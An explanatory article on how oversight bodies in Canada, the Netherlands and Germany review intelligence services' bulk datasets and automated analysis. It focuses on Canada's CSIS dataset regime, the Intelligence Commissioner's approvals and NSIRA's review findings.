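# Oversight of bulk datasets and automated analysis by intelligence services

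## What bulk data and automated analysis are, and who checks them

A bulk dataset is a large collection of personal data, mostly about people or organisations that the intelligence service holding it is not investigating and will not investigate. A leaked customer file, a telephone directory or a register of travellers could each be one. Services collect these datasets whole because they cannot tell beforehand which few records will matter. They then use software to search, compare and analyse the data.

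People hardly ever find out that an intelligence service holds data on them. Citizens can normally ask a public authority what information it has about them, but this right is more limited with intelligence services because they work covertly. In *Supervision over federal intelligence services*, Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI, describes oversight bodies as compensating for this by doing the checks that the people concerned cannot do themselves. Canada has such oversight for the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), the Netherlands for its civilian and military services (the AIVD and MIVD), and Germany for its foreign intelligence service, the Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), and its domestic one, the BfV.

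### What counts as a bulk dataset

The Dutch definition of a bulk dataset is a large collection of data, most of which concerns people or organisations outside any investigation. The CTIVD, the committee that reviews whether the two Dutch services act lawfully, considers a collection large when staff could not feasibly look at everything in it in a targeted way (*Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD*, 2026). Some collections contain millions of rows.

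Canadian law uses a different test. Under the CSIS Act, a "dataset" is an electronic record with a common subject matter that contains personal information and is relevant to CSIS's duties, but that CSIS could not collect or keep under its ordinary powers. According to the Government of Canada's *Dataset Regime*, a dataset may hold very little information or a vast amount. A list of thirty people at a conference could therefore be a dataset under Canadian law but not a bulk dataset under Dutch law.

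### One passenger list, four uses

In a hypothetical case, an intelligence service obtains a list of two million airline passengers, with their names, passport and phone numbers, routes, dates, meal requests and a record of who booked with whom.

A query is a search of a dataset for a particular person or entity. For example, an officer types in one name and gets back three bookings. Somebody already had a reason to be interested in that name, and nobody reads the rest of the list. If the system records who searched, for whom and when, a reviewer has most of what they need, but still needs the reason for the search.

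Next the service runs the whole list against another one, say 40,000 phone numbers from seized handsets, and gets 212 names. Dutch law calls this automated data analysis (GDA in its Dutch abbreviation), a category that covers software that compares, combines or searches data for patterns or profiles. The nearest Canadian term is exploitation, meaning computational analysis of datasets to obtain intelligence that would not otherwise be apparent. But the Canadian terms are hard to apply here, because one lawyer could describe the comparison as 40,000 queries in a row and another as a single act of exploitation. The choice matters because the Director of CSIS can authorise querying in an emergency, and the government's description of that power does not mention exploitation.

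Mining the list for travel patterns is a clearer case of exploitation and of automated data analysis. An analyst might start without a name and search for people who landed in the same city within two days of each other on three occasions but never booked together. Suppose that 20 of the two million passengers are people the service would want to find, and that the search finds 18 of them but also wrongly picks out one in a thousand of the other passengers. The results then contain 18 correct matches and about 2,000 mistaken ones, so fewer than one in a hundred are correct. An investigator may still find the results useful, because 2,000 names are far easier to work through than two million. But about 2,000 travellers have attracted the service's attention by mistake because of when they flew.

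Finally, the service trains a model on the list, for example to estimate how unusual a journey is. Training uses every row but gives no answer about any particular passenger. The model still works after the service deletes the list. The terms "exploitation" and "automated data analysis" do not make it obvious whether they cover the training itself.

A service uses selectors and filters when it taps a stream of communications. A selector is a search term, such as a phone number or an email address, that picks communications out of intercepted traffic. A filter is software that removes communications the service may not keep, such as those of its own citizens. A phone number from the passenger list becomes a selector if an officer has the system search for it in the traffic on a cable. Selectors and filters help determine what data the service will hold, whereas a query searches data it already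 holds. Interception also produces bulk data, but the CTIVD left it out of its 2026 report because a separate and stricter Dutch regime applies to it.

### Why services want the data, and why it intrudes

The simplest use of bulk data is looking things up. For example, an officer who has a phone number from an investigation can find the name that goes with it in a large enough file of subscribers. Analysis of whole datasets can also reveal threats that the service did not know existed, which searching for known names cannot do.

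In 2016 Canada's Federal Court ruled that the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) had exceeded its legal authority by keeping information that related neither to a threat to Canada's security nor to the target of a warrant. Parliament responded in 2019 by creating a legal way for CSIS to keep such data. According to the Government of Canada, a modern service could not carry out its investigations without analysing data on Canadians that has no direct link to a threat.

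In Germany, the case for wider powers has more to do with dependence on allies. According to beck-aktuell's *Nachrichtendienstreform beschlossen* (2026), foreign services, including American ones, supplied the decisive tip in a number of foiled attacks, partly because the German services lacked certain powers, and the government wants to end that dependence. The argument covers much more than bulk data, and it does not establish how many of those tips came from bulk analysis rather than from an informant or an ordinary wiretap.

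Bulk data also affects the privacy of passengers who have done nothing wrong. The CTIVD warns that a bulk dataset can sometimes give a fairly complete picture of parts of a person's private life. In judging how far a dataset intrudes, the Dutch services must consider how much it reveals about identity, location and social networks, how much confidential content it contains, such as messages, and how easily anyone could have looked the data up. The invented passenger list would reveal identities and social networks, and some information about location, although a flight record is much less precise than the position of a phone. A request for a halal or kosher meal also hints at religion, and a request for a diabetic meal hints at health. The Dutch services may process data on either subject only in addition to other data, and only where they cannot avoid it. The CTIVD found no breaches of this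 rule in a sample chosen by risk.

The argument that bulk collection does little harm because almost all the rows go unread has some merit for queries. It is weaker for pattern analysis, where software assesses every passenger and will wrongly pick out some of them. The Canadian ruling of 2016 also weakens the argument, because CSIS exceeded its authority by keeping the information, whether or not its officers read it. The CTIVD expects that artificial intelligence can make bulk data both more useful and more intrusive.

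### The life of a dataset

The main stages are acquisition, classification, approval, access, analysis and deletion. The CTIVD counts seven because it treats periodic reassessment as a separate stage. A reviewer can check something at each stage, but the evidence differs a lot between stages.

The Dutch services acquire bulk datasets from informants, other public bodies, foreign services and commercial sellers, and by hacking or through agents. A reviewer will want to know which legal power the service used, because this affects how long it may keep and use the data. If the AIVD hacks an airline to get the passenger list, it may keep and use the list for eighteen months, and then needs the minister's permission for each further year. If it buys the same list under its general powers, that limit does not apply, but it must periodically reassess whether it has to delete the data.

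The lawyer Peter Schantz objects that Germany's BND routinely buys data from commercial sellers and that no statute regulates the purchases. He worries that buying lets the service avoid conditions it would have to meet if it collected the same data itself. Schantz raised this in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des Gesetzes zur Reform der Nachrichtendienste* (2026), which assesses a draft of the country's 2026 intelligence reform and was requested by the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil liberties organisation.

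Someone then has to recognise the collection as a bulk dataset, or the special safeguards never apply, however intrusive the contents. AIVD and MIVD staff who bring in a dataset are supposed to report it to a specialist team, which decides whether it is a bulk dataset, so a lot depends on individual officers suspecting that they have one. A reviewer has to search the systems to find bulk datasets missing from the register. The specialist team also works out with the investigators which categories of data they need, and makes only those available to them.

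An outsider can still stop a service's plans at the approval stage. In Canada a commissioner or a judge takes part, depending on the kind of dataset. In the Netherlands the service assesses the intrusion and proposes one of three access regimes, and staff may not use the data in their work until the minister has set the regime. But anyone who approves in advance works mainly from documents. They can check whether the reasons are consistent and whether the service needs a list of two million passengers to answer its question, but they cannot see what officers will do with the list a year later.

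A reviewer can see this at the access stage if the service keeps proper records. The Dutch services must put in writing which employees may see which data and enforce those limits technically. A reviewer can compare the written list with the actual permissions in the system, then compare both with the log of who looked up what.

Analysis is harder to check than access. A reviewer can check much of a query from its log, but a pattern search also requires the rule or model, the input data, the resulting hits and some account of what officers did about them. Dutch oversight of analysis is still at the stage of mapping how the services use it. The CTIVD's *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026) records that in September 2025 the committee announced an exploratory inquiry into how the AIVD and MIVD use AI and automated data analysis. The inquiry aims to provide an overall picture of the applications and their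 risks to citizens, which the committee can use to decide whether to examine their lawfulness.

At the end, a reviewer can check whether the time limit for keeping the data has passed, whether anyone renewed it on good grounds, and whether copies survive in a backup or an analyst's folder. Limits vary with the type of data. For the BND's strategic interception, the German cabinet's reform bill allowed storage of content for up to six months and of data about the communications, such as their time and duration, for up to twelve, according to the Bundesregierung's *Intelligence services legislation to be reformed*.

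### Who approves, who reviews and whose decisions bind

In Canada, the Intelligence Commissioner examines three kinds of decision before they take effect: the minister's determination of which classes of Canadian datasets CSIS may collect, the authorisation to keep a foreign dataset (a power the minister has passed to the Director of CSIS), and the Director's emergency authorisations to query a dataset. CSIS needs a Federal Court judge's authorisation to keep a Canadian dataset. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) later examines what CSIS did and makes recommendations.

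In the Netherlands, two bodies check the intelligence services. A panel called the TIB reviews ministers' permission for special powers such as hacking before the services use them, and its rulings are binding. A committee called the CTIVD reviews the services' work afterwards. Its staff have direct access to the services' systems, and employees must answer its questions and can be heard under oath, but its reports ordinarily end in recommendations. Under a Temporary Act in force since July 2024, the head of the service can authorise exploratory hacking for certain cyber investigations without the TIB, and the CTIVD has binding powers over it instead. The CTIVD also has binding oversight of new end dates for bulk datasets. The government has decided to create a single body for both review and oversight, the College van Toetsing en Toezicht, but the law to set it up was still in preparation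 in mid-2026.

Four German bodies oversee the intelligence services, and their responsibilities overlap. The Independent Control Council has supervised the BND's technical surveillance since around the start of 2022. The G10 Commission, named after the article of the constitution that protects the secrecy of telecommunications, deals with interference in that right. A parliamentary panel receives government reports on the services' general activities and important operations. The BfDI checks the handling of personal data, but it may not examine interference with telecommunications secrecy or inspect data collected under the G10 Act on its own initiative. Different bodies could therefore be responsible for checking the same passenger details, depending on whether the BND bought them or extracted them from intercepted email.

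| Country | Body | Approves beforehand | Reviews afterwards | Do its decisions bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Intelligence Commissioner | Classes of Canadian datasets, keeping foreign datasets, emergency queries | No | Yes |
| Canada | Federal Court | Keeping Canadian datasets | Not routinely | Yes |
| Canada | NSIRA | No | CSIS's activities | No, it recommends |
| Netherlands | TIB | Special powers such as hacking | No | Yes |
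| Netherlands | CTIVD | No | Lawfulness of what the AIVD and MIVD do | On some matters, including new end dates for bulk datasets |
| Germany (before the 2026 reform) | Independent Control Council | BND technical surveillance | BND technical surveillance | Yes, on approvals |
| Germany (before the 2026 reform) | G10 Commission | Interference with telecommunications secrecy | The same | Yes |
| Germany (before the 2026 reform) | Parliamentary panel | No | General activities and important operations | No |
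| Germany (before the 2026 reform) | BfDI | No | Handling of personal data | No, it can object |

The German rows are due to change. On 13 November 2026 the Bundestag passed a reform of intelligence law by 308 votes to 190, with 71 abstentions, according to its *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform des Nachrichtendienstrechts* (2026). The timing was partly due to the Constitutional Court, which had given the legislature until the end of the year to repair the BND's rules on intercepting communications between Germany and other countries. Under the cabinet's bill, the Independent Control Council would take over the G10 Commission's work and approve especially intrusive measures in advance, while the law on the parliamentary panel would not change. Rath (2026) reported in *Gesetzentwurf der Bundesregierung* that the Council would also become responsible for the BfV, with what the government calls court-like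 control.

The government argues that oversight had become fragmented, and the BfDI had long made a similar complaint. The law allowed the various oversight bodies to exchange information only on general matters, not on particular cases. The interior ministry's draft of July 2026 chose to address this by ending the BfDI's oversight of the BND and the BfV. Ulrich Kelber, a former commissioner, attacked that choice in *Maßlos, unkontrolliert und intransparent* (2026). He predicted that technical knowledge and experience from hundreds of inspections would be lost. He also pointed out that the change would create a new split, since the BfDI would still oversee the police and military intelligence.

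His most practical objection is that the Council would have to send the services a "review programme" two years ahead, along with any later changes. An inspector of bulk data needs to see permissions and logs as they normally are, and advance notice gives a service time to tidy them up. The government can fairly answer that prior approval of the most intrusive measures makes up for some of this, though prior approval would not reveal an officer who still has access to a dataset after changing jobs. The Bundestag amended the bill before passing it, so criticisms of the July draft may not all apply to the final law.

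The reform also creates more to check. Once the new law applies, the BfV may use AI-supported data analysis, beck-aktuell reports, and the July draft also contained rules on AI analysis by the BND. Schantz found those rules surprisingly thin. They gave the Independent Control Council no control over the analysis and set no requirements for data quality or for the material the BND trains its models on.

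## Approving the retention of a dataset in Canada

Canada's procedure grew out of a dispute over the phrase "strictly necessary" in section 12 of the CSIS Act. CSIS investigates threats under this section, which allows it to collect and keep information only to that extent. In 2015 the Security Intelligence Review Committee, NSIRA's predecessor, examined the bulk datasets that CSIS was acquiring. According to NSIRA, the committee saw no evidence that CSIS had systematically considered the "strictly necessary" test, and found its procedures and legal guidance inconsistent with the practice of close allies.

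After the committee's annual report, the Federal Court ruled against CSIS in the 2016 "Associated Data" decision. The Court applied the same "strictly necessary" test and held that CSIS had acted unlawfully by keeping information unrelated to threats beyond the time limits of its warrants. But the judge, Simon Noël, had also heard evidence that the information could help to identify threats, according to testimony to a parliamentary committee on openparliament.ca. Noël has been Intelligence Commissioner since 2022 and now rules on datasets under the law that Parliament passed in response to his decision.

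That law, sections 11.01 to 11.25 of the CSIS Act, has been in force since July 2019. It sets a different test for each stage. CSIS may collect a dataset if it is "relevant" to its duties and may keep a Canadian or foreign dataset if doing so is "likely to assist" those duties. The "strictly necessary" test applies again only when an employee wants to search or analyse the data. Under the easier test, CSIS can therefore keep a person's data for years even if that person never turns up in a search, which the Court had not allowed under section 12.

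### From collection to use

Under the Government of Canada's *Canadian Security Intelligence Service Act*, the procedure depends on whether the dataset is publicly available, Canadian or foreign. A publicly available dataset was open to the public when CSIS collected it. A Canadian dataset relates mostly to Canadians or people in Canada, and a foreign dataset mostly to non-Canadians abroad. The invented list of two million airline passengers would probably be a Canadian dataset if it covered flights between Toronto and Vancouver, and a foreign one if it covered flights between Lisbon and Nairobi, even if a few thousand of the passengers were Canadian.

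CSIS may collect a Canadian dataset only if it reasonably believes that the dataset belongs to an approved class. A class describes a type of dataset. The Minister of Public Safety determines each class and the Intelligence Commissioner approves it, but neither has to examine a particular dataset. The minister needs to conclude only that searching or analysing datasets of that type could lead to relevant results.

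NSIRA reports that when CSIS applied in 2021 to keep its first Canadian dataset, the Federal Court objected that "just about anything under the sun" could fit into one of the classes. CSIS answered that the regime had other safeguards, including tight control of access. The Intelligence Commissioner can refuse a class, and between 2021 and 2025 did so once, in 2023. In May 2025 the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner (2025) dealt with the second renewal of another class from 2023. The minister had updated the reasons for that class to answer the Commissioner's earlier remarks.

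After CSIS collects a dataset, an employee formally designated for dataset work evaluates it. The employee confirms which kind of dataset it is, and may translate, decrypt and organise it. The original Act banned querying and exploitation during this period, but evaluating a dataset requires looking at it, and the line between looking and querying is not obvious. In 2024 the Commissioner raised concerns that CSIS had gone too far with one search during an evaluation. The Director replied in January 2025 that the search had not broken the law, but he referred it for an independent internal review, according to the *Annual Report of the Intelligence Commissioner* (2026).

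CSIS also has to remove some information from datasets. It might have to delete requests for diabetic meals from the passenger list, because the Act protects health information that people can reasonably expect to remain private. From a foreign dataset, CSIS must remove rows about Canadians and people in Canada, then destroy them, collect them as a separate dataset or add them to a Canadian dataset whose authorisation allows it. From a Canadian dataset, it must delete confidential communications between lawyers and their clients.

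CSIS can keep a publicly available dataset without anyone's approval, and the Act sets no time limit, so classifying a dataset this way spares CSIS a lot of work. NSIRA found that CSIS's policies did not require staff to check whether people might still reasonably expect privacy in such data. It was particularly concerned about data from commercial brokers, who may have collected it unlawfully.

To keep a Canadian dataset, CSIS needs the minister's approval and then a Federal Court judge's authorisation. The judge must be satisfied that keeping the dataset is likely to assist CSIS and that CSIS has dealt with the health, legal and other information as the Act requires. CSIS must also identify in its application any privacy concern it considers exceptional or novel. For foreign datasets, the minister delegated the decision to the Director of CSIS in September 2019. The Intelligence Commissioner,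 who must be a retired judge, is therefore the only person outside CSIS who has to agree to the retention of a foreign dataset.

Once CSIS has its authorisation, designated employees can use the dataset under section 11.2 of the Act. They may query or exploit it as far as strictly necessary to investigate threats, reduce threats or carry out security screening. They may also do so when the minister of defence or the minister of foreign affairs requires help with foreign intelligence. An investigator who wants a search must send a request to the data branch, where a designated analyst runs the search.

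CSIS must store Canadian and foreign datasets apart from its other information. It must also keep records of each query and exploitation and their results, and verify at random that staff followed the rules. The duties for publicly available datasets are lighter. Section 11.24 requires records of each exploitation but not of each query. A reviewer should therefore be able to reconstruct a pattern analysis of a public telephone directory, but might find no record of an officer looking up one name in it unless CSIS chose to log queries.

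### Urgent searches before approval

The Director can authorise the use of a dataset that has no valid authorisation if someone's life or safety is at stake, or if important intelligence would lose its value during the normal procedure. The Commissioner must also approve this use, and CSIS must send NSIRA the authorisation, the results and an account of what it did with them. Since the 2024 amendments, section 11.22 of the Act has covered exploitation as well as queries, so in an emergency CSIS could run a pattern search over the whole passenger list before anyone outside the service had agreed that it could keep the list.

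The Commissioner approved one urgent search in 2021 and none in the next four years. The 2021 search concerned the first Canadian dataset, which CSIS was asking the Federal Court for permission to keep. NSIRA found the initial searches extremely broad, with a very large margin for dates of birth, and they produced many hits. CSIS checked the matching names against its operational database and found nothing on any of the full names. It concluded that it could not rule these people out, and kept partial matches and names that were too common to rule out. By that reasoning CSIS could justify keeping almost any match, because it treated both unknown people and people with common names as unresolved.

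In March 2022 CSIS reported that it would take no investigative steps on the results without further information, and that it had kept them all in case it had to destroy the dataset. NSIRA concluded that the results did not meet the "strictly necessary" test and recommended that CSIS destroy them immediately.

In December 2017, while the bill was before Parliament, the law professor Craig Forcese told a committee that it had rules for keeping the results of ordinary queries but none for urgent ones (openparliament.ca, 2017). The Act now has rules for urgent queries too, and CSIS must destroy without delay any results that do not meet them. The "strictly necessary" test already applied to the results at issue in 2021, but CSIS read it very loosely, so a missing rule does not explain what happened then.

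### What Parliament changed in 2024

Parliament amended the regime through Bill C-70, *An Act respecting countering foreign interference*. The changes took effect on 20 June 2024, as the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner (2024) noted when it approved a foreign dataset that August.

| | Original rules (July 2019) | Current rules (since June 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to evaluate a dataset | 90 days | 180 days |
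| Longest authorisation for a Canadian dataset | 2 years | 5 years |
| Longest authorisation for a foreign dataset | 5 years | 10 years |
| Information about health, and about Canadians in foreign datasets | CSIS must delete or remove it | CSIS must take reasonable measures to do so |
| Use for security screening | Publicly available and foreign datasets | All three kinds |
| Urgent use before approval | Queries | Queries and exploitation |
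| Deadline for the Director to decide on a foreign dataset | None | None |

The longer periods mean fewer outside checks. Under the 2019 version of the Act, CSIS would have needed at least five judicial authorisations to keep a Canadian dataset for ten years, and now it needs two. Keeping a foreign dataset for ten years would have required the Commissioner's approval twice, and now requires it once. CSIS can still apply for renewal when a period ends. If it does not, it must destroy the dataset within 30 days.

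CSIS must now take "reasonable measures" to remove information about Canadians from foreign datasets. The original duty, read literally, was absolute, so one missed row was a breach. Nobody could guarantee full removal across millions of rows, especially when nothing in a row gives a person's nationality. The new wording is more realistic, but to establish a breach, a reviewer who finds a leftover Canadian record now also has to show that CSIS's search methods were inadequate.

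Another amendment allows CSIS to keep information about a Canadian that turns up in a query of a foreign dataset, if the information meets the test for retaining query results. CSIS must still remove the record from the dataset.

### Ten applications and three approvals

CSIS already held bulk data when the regime began, and Parliament treated this data as if it had been collected on 13 July 2019, which started the 90-day period. On the ninetieth day, 11 October, CSIS submitted ten applications to its Director for permission to keep foreign datasets. The Intelligence Commissioner approved the first on 16 December 2020, fourteen months later. By December 2022 CSIS had sent him only two more, and he had approved both.

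The applications were delayed inside CSIS. The service had 90 days to bring a foreign dataset to the Director's attention, but the Director had no deadline for deciding. In his first decision, the then Commissioner recommended that CSIS explain how data from before the regime was still likely to assist it. CSIS then added this explanation to the remaining applications. It told NSIRA that a shortage of resources slowed the edits and that no statutory deadline applied. The Commissioner's review took less time. The Commissioner's office received one authorisation on 19 July 2024 and another on 19 September 2025, and the Commissioner decided on them in 20 and 18 days.

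While the applications waited, CSIS held the data without outside approval. Staff could not use it in ordinary work, though they could have asked to query it in an emergency. The Commissioner wrote that he was "unconvinced" that Parliament had intended such a long delay. Applications could sit for years because the Act set no time limit for the decision on foreign datasets. NSIRA recommended one, but the 2024 amendments lengthened CSIS's retention periods without adding it, and the September 2026 version of the Act still has no limit.

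CSIS was also slow to use the data once it had approval. By April 2023, more than two years after the first approval, nobody had queried the dataset it covered. In 2020 nobody could have done so lawfully, because CSIS had not designated any employees to query or exploit Canadian or foreign datasets.

### Whether the law or CSIS was at fault

CSIS blamed the law, telling the minister in a classified annual report that the regime was "incapable of managing the volume and variety of data needed" for a robust analytics programme with the control and oversight that Parliament intended. In November 2022, it also told NSIRA that the 90-day evaluation period was too restrictive and had often caused it to miss opportunities to collect data.

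NSIRA replied that CSIS had been closely involved in drafting the regime and had then under-resourced it. The unit responsible for querying and exploiting the datasets had vacancies, and maintaining its tools took rare technical skills. NSIRA concluded from demonstrations that the systems were not designed for using bulk data lawfully. In 2023 CSIS had more resources but chose to spend them on another kind of collection. It was also turning to its section 12 powers, which need no outside approval for datasets, a practice NSIRA considered inconsistent with the Act.

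CSIS has a point that the approval process is burdensome. Someone has to examine each dataset, check it for health information and information about Canadians, and write an application that will satisfy a judge or the Commissioner. CSIS described its dataset systems as manual, resource-intensive and prone to error, and more staff would not simplify the legal steps. But the time limits do not explain why CSIS obtained approval for a dataset when it had nobody who could search it.

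The approvals since then give CSIS's complaint little support. They rose to three in 2023, under the old limits. In 2025, the first full year under the longer limits, the Commissioner approved only one dataset that he had not approved before. These numbers are small and do not include datasets that CSIS wanted but never collected. Still, if the 90-day limit had been the main obstacle, doubling it should have led to more new datasets.

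NSIRA's evidence is also getting old, since its review covered January 2019 to June 2022, with some later material. According to openparliament.ca, Noël told a parliamentary committee that the report dealt with the beginning of the regime. He said some newer CSIS policies looked serious to him, though assessing them was not his job, and he hoped NSIRA would produce an updated report.

### What the Commissioner checked before approving ten years

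In October 2025 Noël approved the retention of a foreign dataset for ten years, the first renewal under the regime. Most of the dataset's contents are secret, but the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *Intelligence Commissioner Decision and Reasons* (2025) explains his reasoning. CSIS had evaluated the data in 2019, so it was probably among the ten applications of October 2019. Noël first approved it in August 2024, for one year, although CSIS had requested five.

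Noël had shortened the period because of a file name. In 2022 CSIS had found leftover working documents from dataset evaluations, some of which contained information about Canadians that it should have destroyed. An internal note listed the files, and the name of one combined a reference to this dataset with the word "Canadians". The application did not mention the file. Noël knew about it only because the Director had attached the note to a letter about a different dataset. In January 2025 the Director explained that the file had been empty and that CSIS had established this in August 2023. CSIS had destroyed the working documents in April 2022, so Noël had to rely on its written account. He accepted the explanation, but told CSIS to report possible compliance incidents without delay instead of waiting until it had confirmed them.

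For the renewal, he had the Director's authorisation, CSIS's application, a description of the dataset with random samples of the data, documents on the compliance incident, and charts of the government's intelligence requirements. He compared the samples with those from the previous year, noticed a few slight differences, and asked CSIS to confirm that he had understood the reason for them.

The Intelligence Commissioner had to judge whether the Director's conclusions were reasonable, which in Canadian law means justified, transparent and intelligible. He does not decide from scratch whether CSIS should have the data. The Director had to conclude that the dataset was foreign, that keeping it was likely to assist CSIS, and that CSIS had met its duties regarding health information and information about Canadians.

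The Director relied on CSIS's assessment that almost all of the dataset's tables related mostly to non-Canadians when deciding whether it was foreign. Noël had accepted this the year before, and he accepted it again because the contents had not changed apart from two deleted records.

The Director took "likely to assist" to mean a reasonable probability, which is more than a possibility but can be less than an even chance, so a dataset with a one in three chance of helping might pass. Noël called the threshold low. For a renewal, though, he can also look at what CSIS has already done with the data. CSIS reported how many queries it had made during the year (the public version leaves out the number) and described results that had supported investigations. This is much better evidence than a prediction, and Noël found that the dataset had assisted CSIS.

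The third conclusion was more difficult because one query had found two records about a permanent resident of Canada with suspected links to a terrorist organisation. The Act counts permanent residents as Canadians. CSIS deleted both records from the dataset and informed NSIRA. Either the evaluation had missed them or the person had become a permanent resident after the evaluation. Noël wanted to know whether CSIS had been aware of the person's status before it ran the query, and whether it had kept any of the results.

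The answer matters because CSIS needs a judge's authorisation to keep a Canadian dataset but not a foreign one. If staff can knowingly look up Canadians in a foreign dataset and keep what they find, they can get some of the benefit of a Canadian dataset without going to court. Noël asked for more information but approved the dataset without waiting for it. He thought the question did not make the Director's conclusions unreasonable.

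The approval also covers data that CSIS does not yet have. The previous authorisation had allowed CSIS only to remove certain information. The new one lets it correct errors, fill gaps and add new records from the original source, as long as they fit the dataset's subject. To justify the full ten years, the Director argued that the threat would probably remain a priority and that the information would keep its value. Noël found this explanation much better than earlier ones, but added that CSIS should not expect the maximum period automatically.

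He did not search the dataset himself or run his own test for missed Canadians. One query happened to find the two records, so they can't be used to estimate how many others remain. He also did not inspect the logs behind CSIS's summary of its queries, which is the kind of check NSIRA can make with its direct access to CSIS's systems. None of the three conclusions requires the Director to weigh the dataset's usefulness against the intrusion on the foreigners in it, whereas the Dutch services have to assess the intrusion.

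### How many datasets have passed, and how much CSIS uses them

By the end of 2025 the Commissioner's office had given 13 approvals for 11 foreign datasets. It gave one a year from 2020 to 2022, three in 2023, four in 2024 and three in 2025, two of which were renewals. From 2021 to 2025 it refused no requests, though it attached a condition to one approval in 2024. The count excludes Canadian datasets because the Federal Court authorises them.

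The other renewal in 2025 was for the dataset from December 2020, which nobody had queried by April 2023 and which CSIS had queried only a few times by the end of the five years. According to the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner, Noël wrote that the low number of queries undermined the Director's conclusion that keeping the dataset was likely to assist the service. He also asked CSIS to consider in future how the age of the information affects its usefulness. In his view, the "likely to assist" test depends partly on whether CSIS has the resources and capacity to use the data effectively. The understaffing that NSIRA criticised could therefore become a legal reason to refuse a dataset. This time CSIS explained why it had made so few queries, and Noël approved the renewal.

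## Deciding which legal rules a dataset falls under

The Intelligence Commissioner can refuse a foreign dataset only if CSIS brings it to him, which it does only after deciding that the dataset rules apply. CSIS could instead treat the data as information it needs for an investigation and hold it under section 12, its ordinary investigative power. Unless the way CSIS obtains the data requires a warrant, no judge or commissioner then has to approve. CSIS also would not have to store the data separately, limit searches to designated employees or record each search, because those duties come from the dataset rules.

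The choice may also affect what happens when a reviewer finds a breach. According to the Federal Court's *Amended Reasons for Judicial Authorizations* (2024), NSIRA can report an unlawful query or exploitation of a dataset to the Director of CSIS, who must send the report to the court. A judge can then make orders. This is a considerable power for an agency that can otherwise only make recommendations. But the power applies to datasets, and CSIS could argue that a list it holds under section 12 is not a dataset.

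### What NSIRA examined

NSIRA's review 21-15 was the first to examine how CSIS applied the dataset rules. DataGuidance's *Canada* (2024) reports that NSIRA announced the review on 28 March 2024. This was almost two years after the end of the period the review mainly covers.

NSIRA read documents, held four interviews about the first Canadian dataset and received eight briefings between February 2021 and June 2023, including a demonstration of the dataset systems. It also had direct access to CSIS's systems and repositories, so it could look for data that CSIS had not labelled as a dataset.

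In September 2021 CSIS told NSIRA that it had destroyed all foreign datasets that were not awaiting the Director's decision. But in October 2022 NSIRA's searches turned up files with tens of thousands of entries of personal information about Canadians, which CSIS had extracted from foreign datasets while preparing for the 2019 law. CSIS said it had kept them under "implicit" section 12 authorities. NSIRA did not accept this as a reason to keep files that CSIS should have destroyed, but CSIS still held them in August 2023.

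NSIRA also found an operational report that contained what amounted to a Canadian dataset and was accessible to everyone who used the system. When NSIRA asked about it, CSIS first replied that it had already destroyed the report, but then found it and treated the matter as a compliance incident. NSIRA searched again and found another such report.

The review has 17 findings and 13 recommendations. The findings cover CSIS's reading of the law, its dealings with the Federal Court, the lack of a deadline for foreign datasets, its policies, stray copies of data, training, resources, and one dataset that NSIRA studied in detail. The only favourable finding is that the training for designated dataset employees was clear. Four of the recommendations are for CSIS to destroy data.

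### How CSIS changed its reading of the law

The original Act applied the dataset rules to personal data that did not "directly and immediately" relate to a threat. At first CSIS treated the rules as compulsory for all such data. They would have covered the hypothetical passenger list, because most of the two million passengers have nothing to do with any threat. A list of known extremist travellers could have stayed under section 12.

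CSIS reconsidered this in 2021 and had adopted a different reading by April 2022. It would first ask whether it could collect the data under section 12, or under its powers for security screening and foreign intelligence. It would use the dataset rules only if none of those powers applied. CSIS also thought it could collect and search a dataset under section 12, then move it to the dataset rules if it wanted to keep it.

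By June 2023 CSIS was giving section 12 collection full priority. It showed NSIRA a list that was a clear example of a foreign dataset, and said it could collect the list under either set of rules because hostile actors might be on it. Under section 12 it would search the list, keep any results related to a threat and destroy the rest.

CSIS's dataset policies and its 2019 training still followed the first interpretation, although the policies left the employees who collected a dataset to decide which power applied.

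### Whether section 12 became a second route

Craig Forcese, in *Squaring the Constitutional Circle with CSIS Datasets*, described the 2019 rules as a quid pro quo in which CSIS could collect data more freely and outsiders would check what it kept. NSIRA objects that the new reading lets CSIS collect more freely without those outside checks.

NSIRA accepts that section 12 covers some datasets, but it is concerned that CSIS had begun to justify section 12 collection by arguing that data might be useful. That is close to the test for the dataset rules, whereas section 12 requires the data to be strictly necessary. If CSIS only has to show that a hostile person may be on a list, longer lists pass the test more easily. For example, if one person in 100,000 is of interest to CSIS, a list of thirty conference guests has about a 0.03 per cent chance of including such a person, while the two million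 passengers would probably include about twenty. Section 12 would then cover the largest datasets most easily, even though they contain the most people of no interest.

NSIRA also worries about the period before CSIS has decided which rules apply. At the time, the Act did not mention this period, so staff had little guidance on what they could do with the data. And if CSIS can search a list under section 12 first and classify it later, it hardly needs the emergency search power, which requires the Commissioner's approval.

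CSIS has a reasonable argument that Parliament meant the dataset rules to add to its powers. Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2024) describes the rules as an "ancillary" power that supplements what CSIS could already collect, and warns that their unclear scope could shrink CSIS's existing powers. Parliament passed the rules after a judge questioned whether the law was keeping pace with technology, which would be an odd reason to take powers away.

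The section 12 route could be better for privacy in some cases. If CSIS searches the passenger list once and destroys the rest, it holds the other passengers' data for much less time than under a ten-year authorisation. But nobody outside CSIS has to confirm that it destroyed anything, and in one of the two cases NSIRA examined, CSIS kept the whole dataset.

### The first Canadian datasets before the Federal Court

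CSIS asked other federal departments and agencies for the data, some of which a foreign agency had supplied. It arrived in 26 spreadsheets, which CSIS later presented to the court as two datasets. The unit that received the spreadsheets treated everything other departments disclosed to it as section 12 information, and did not know that colleagues were discussing an application to the court. The unit looked up at least two of the names in CSIS's operational database and found information on one of them.

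CSIS gave NSIRA two reasons why these searches were not queries. It said that staff had searched its files for names on the passenger list, rather than searching the list itself, and that they had not been seeking intelligence, since they had not reported the results. But the direction of a search makes little difference, because an officer can discover that a suspect took the flight either by looking up passengers in CSIS's files or by looking up the suspect in the passenger list. The purpose is harder to judge because NSIRA received conflicting accounts and could not establish why staff had run the searches.

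CSIS then invoked the dataset rules and obtained approval for the urgent searches of 2021, which were very broad. It kept partial name matches and names too common to rule out, and stored them in its operational system as section 12 information. It could therefore have kept these matches even if a judge had refused to let it keep the datasets.

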